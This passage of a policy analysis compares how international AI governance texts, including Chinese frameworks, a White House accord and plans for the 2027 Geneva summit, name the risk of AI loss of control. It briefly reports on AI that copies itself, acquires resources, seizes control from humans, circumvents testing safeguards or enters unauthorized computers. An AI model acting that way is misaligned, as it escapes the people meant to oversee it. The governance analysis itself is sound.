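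The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in Macron's meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared risk limits. Even the most explicit of these texts therefore does not fulfill the Seoul promise on thresholds.

### Chinese texts

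China signed neither of the autumn texts, but its own AI Safety Governance Framework names loss of control as a risk. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. That version lists, among future risks, AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

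This makes it less likely that China was absent from the Seoul list because of the control wording. A government that objected to naming autonomous replication in May would probably not have let an official committee name it in September. China might accept a phrase in its own document and refuse it in one drafted by Britain and South Korea, but then it would have been objecting to something other than the hazard.

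At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi Jinping said that "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to pick encouraging quotations.

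MIRI interprets Xi's phrase to mean that AI could escape human control. The phrase alone could also describe a technology that society fails to manage. But Xi mentioned "abuses and malicious use" separately in the same passage, so he probably meant something other than misuse. He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for a "consensus-based global governance framework".

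The clearest statement was a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that no outlet of such authority had made such a strong statement about existential risk before, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

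Qiushi is a party journal and would be unlikely to print an essay that the leadership disliked, although such an essay is not a negotiating position. A report released at the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, had also warned of risks to "even human survival", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That report is partly foreign, since Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. These documents make it very unlikely that China endorsed the New Delhi declaration because it thought loss of control was fanciful.

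### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, eight days after the leaders' call. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its contents as internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Internal controls" is an auditors' term for a company's own procedures for preventing errors and misconduct, and does not refer to AI escaping human control.

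The closest thing to loss of control in press summaries is a set of protections against "unintended system access", reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). After July, this could well mean AI agents getting into computers they aren't authorized to use. It could also mean human intruders, or an employee using a password they shouldn't have. Like the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control", it can cover loss of control without naming it explicitly.

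Judging by the published summaries, the accord calls for companies to supervise themselves and let auditors check them, but it does not name what might go wrong if they fail. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The approach resembles the section on secure AI in the New Delhi declaration. That section refers to "industry-led voluntary measures", which the news outlet MeriTalk had considered close to the Trump administration's positions.

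The accord still shows some change in the American position. In New Delhi, Kratsios had recalled with approval that Vice President Vance wanted to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". By September the president was signing a pact on safety standards and planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The American government had become willing to discuss safety with its own companies, but since Trump returned to office it had still not joined an international text that names loss of control.

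In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify and report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | Closest wording on control | Did they endorse the New Delhi declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | EU | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes |
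| Xi's speech | 2026 | China | "forestall loss of control" | Yes |
| Leaders' call for control | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | "circumventing testing safeguards" | The EU and at least eight of the countries; Turkey did not |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | United States and six companies | "unintended system access" (press summary) | Yes |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | "loss of control" | At least five of the countries |

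### What Switzerland has published about Geneva

Switzerland began planning to host a summit before the New Delhi meeting. In a discussion paper from that period, released by the communications department, UVEK (2026), officials told the government that it was time to give India a clear signal about hosting the next summit. One of their arguments for Geneva was that the summits were becoming more important geopolitically.

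The Geneva summit is to take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026 and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

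The word "safe" is therefore back, after India left it out of the declaration. But the phrase is about safe *use*, which suggests a hospital or a ministry using AI carefully more than a laboratory keeping control of its newest model. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, does not mention loss of control, although it appeared weeks after the July break-in. It does say that the framework is meant to stay "sufficiently open to accommodate developments in a rapidly evolving field", which would allow Switzerland to add the subject if it wanted to.

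According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, named other threats when he spoke for about 40 countries at a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 July: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. That focus is not surprising, because he was speaking as chair of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group concerned with human rights on the internet.

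Pressure for a stronger agenda has come mostly from the Swiss parliament. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members from every parliamentary group demanded in early October that the summit focus on global AI risks. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. Andrey (2026) wrote in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* on 25 November that the government had first hesitated but now recommends that parliament accept the motion. Andrey helped to write the motion and may be describing its progress too favourably. The column does not mention loss of control by name, and "extreme risks" could equally mean biological weapons.

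No government is on record asking Switzerland to bring back the Seoul wording. The governments that care most about the subject have been raising it in other forums. The September call, signed by leaders, addresses its request for an institution to UN members and does not mention the AI summits. Britain is looking to the G20, and France held its own meeting seven months before Geneva. These governments may just be waiting for a Swiss draft to amend.

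### Whether a leaders' declaration is the right place

A defender of the New Delhi declaration could argue that loss of control is a technical subject that belongs in scientific reports and regulations, so its absence from a text of a page or two signed by 90 countries means very little.

There are good reasons to leave a definition of loss of control out of summit declarations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, and the scientists advising governments changed their definition within about a year. Diplomats drafting a text in a few weeks are unlikely to do better, and a clumsy definition could be worse than none. Companies also have more reason to care about the EU's code, which affects how they comply with the law, than about a non-binding declaration.

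People consulted about the Geneva summit seem to share some of this impatience. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), based on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, found a wish among contributors to move beyond declarations. The organisers did not claim the sample was representative, and people who answer a call for submissions are probably more interested than most in practical work.

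The argument is a good reason to keep detail out of a declaration, but a weaker reason not to name the hazard at all, because that takes very little space. The Seoul ministers named it in one sentence, and the Paris Call does so in three words at the end of a clause. Leaders also seem willing to use such language, since leaders and ministers of 24 countries signed the September call or the Paris Call within about seven weeks.

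Expert and regulatory texts also don't record what governments acknowledge to each other, as a summit declaration does. The EU's code applies to companies that want to sell in Europe, and the Chinese framework to companies in China. A Kenyan or Chilean official who wants to raise loss of control with Washington or Beijing would gain little by citing either one. If all of these governments had endorsed a sentence on it, the official could cite that, though it would carry little weight.

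That shared record has become thinner since 2023. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks. The Chinese texts support this, and the White House accord supports it more weakly. But the United States, China and India are all absent from the September list and the Paris Call. The Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "unintended issues of control", is still the only summit text with control wording that all three have endorsed.
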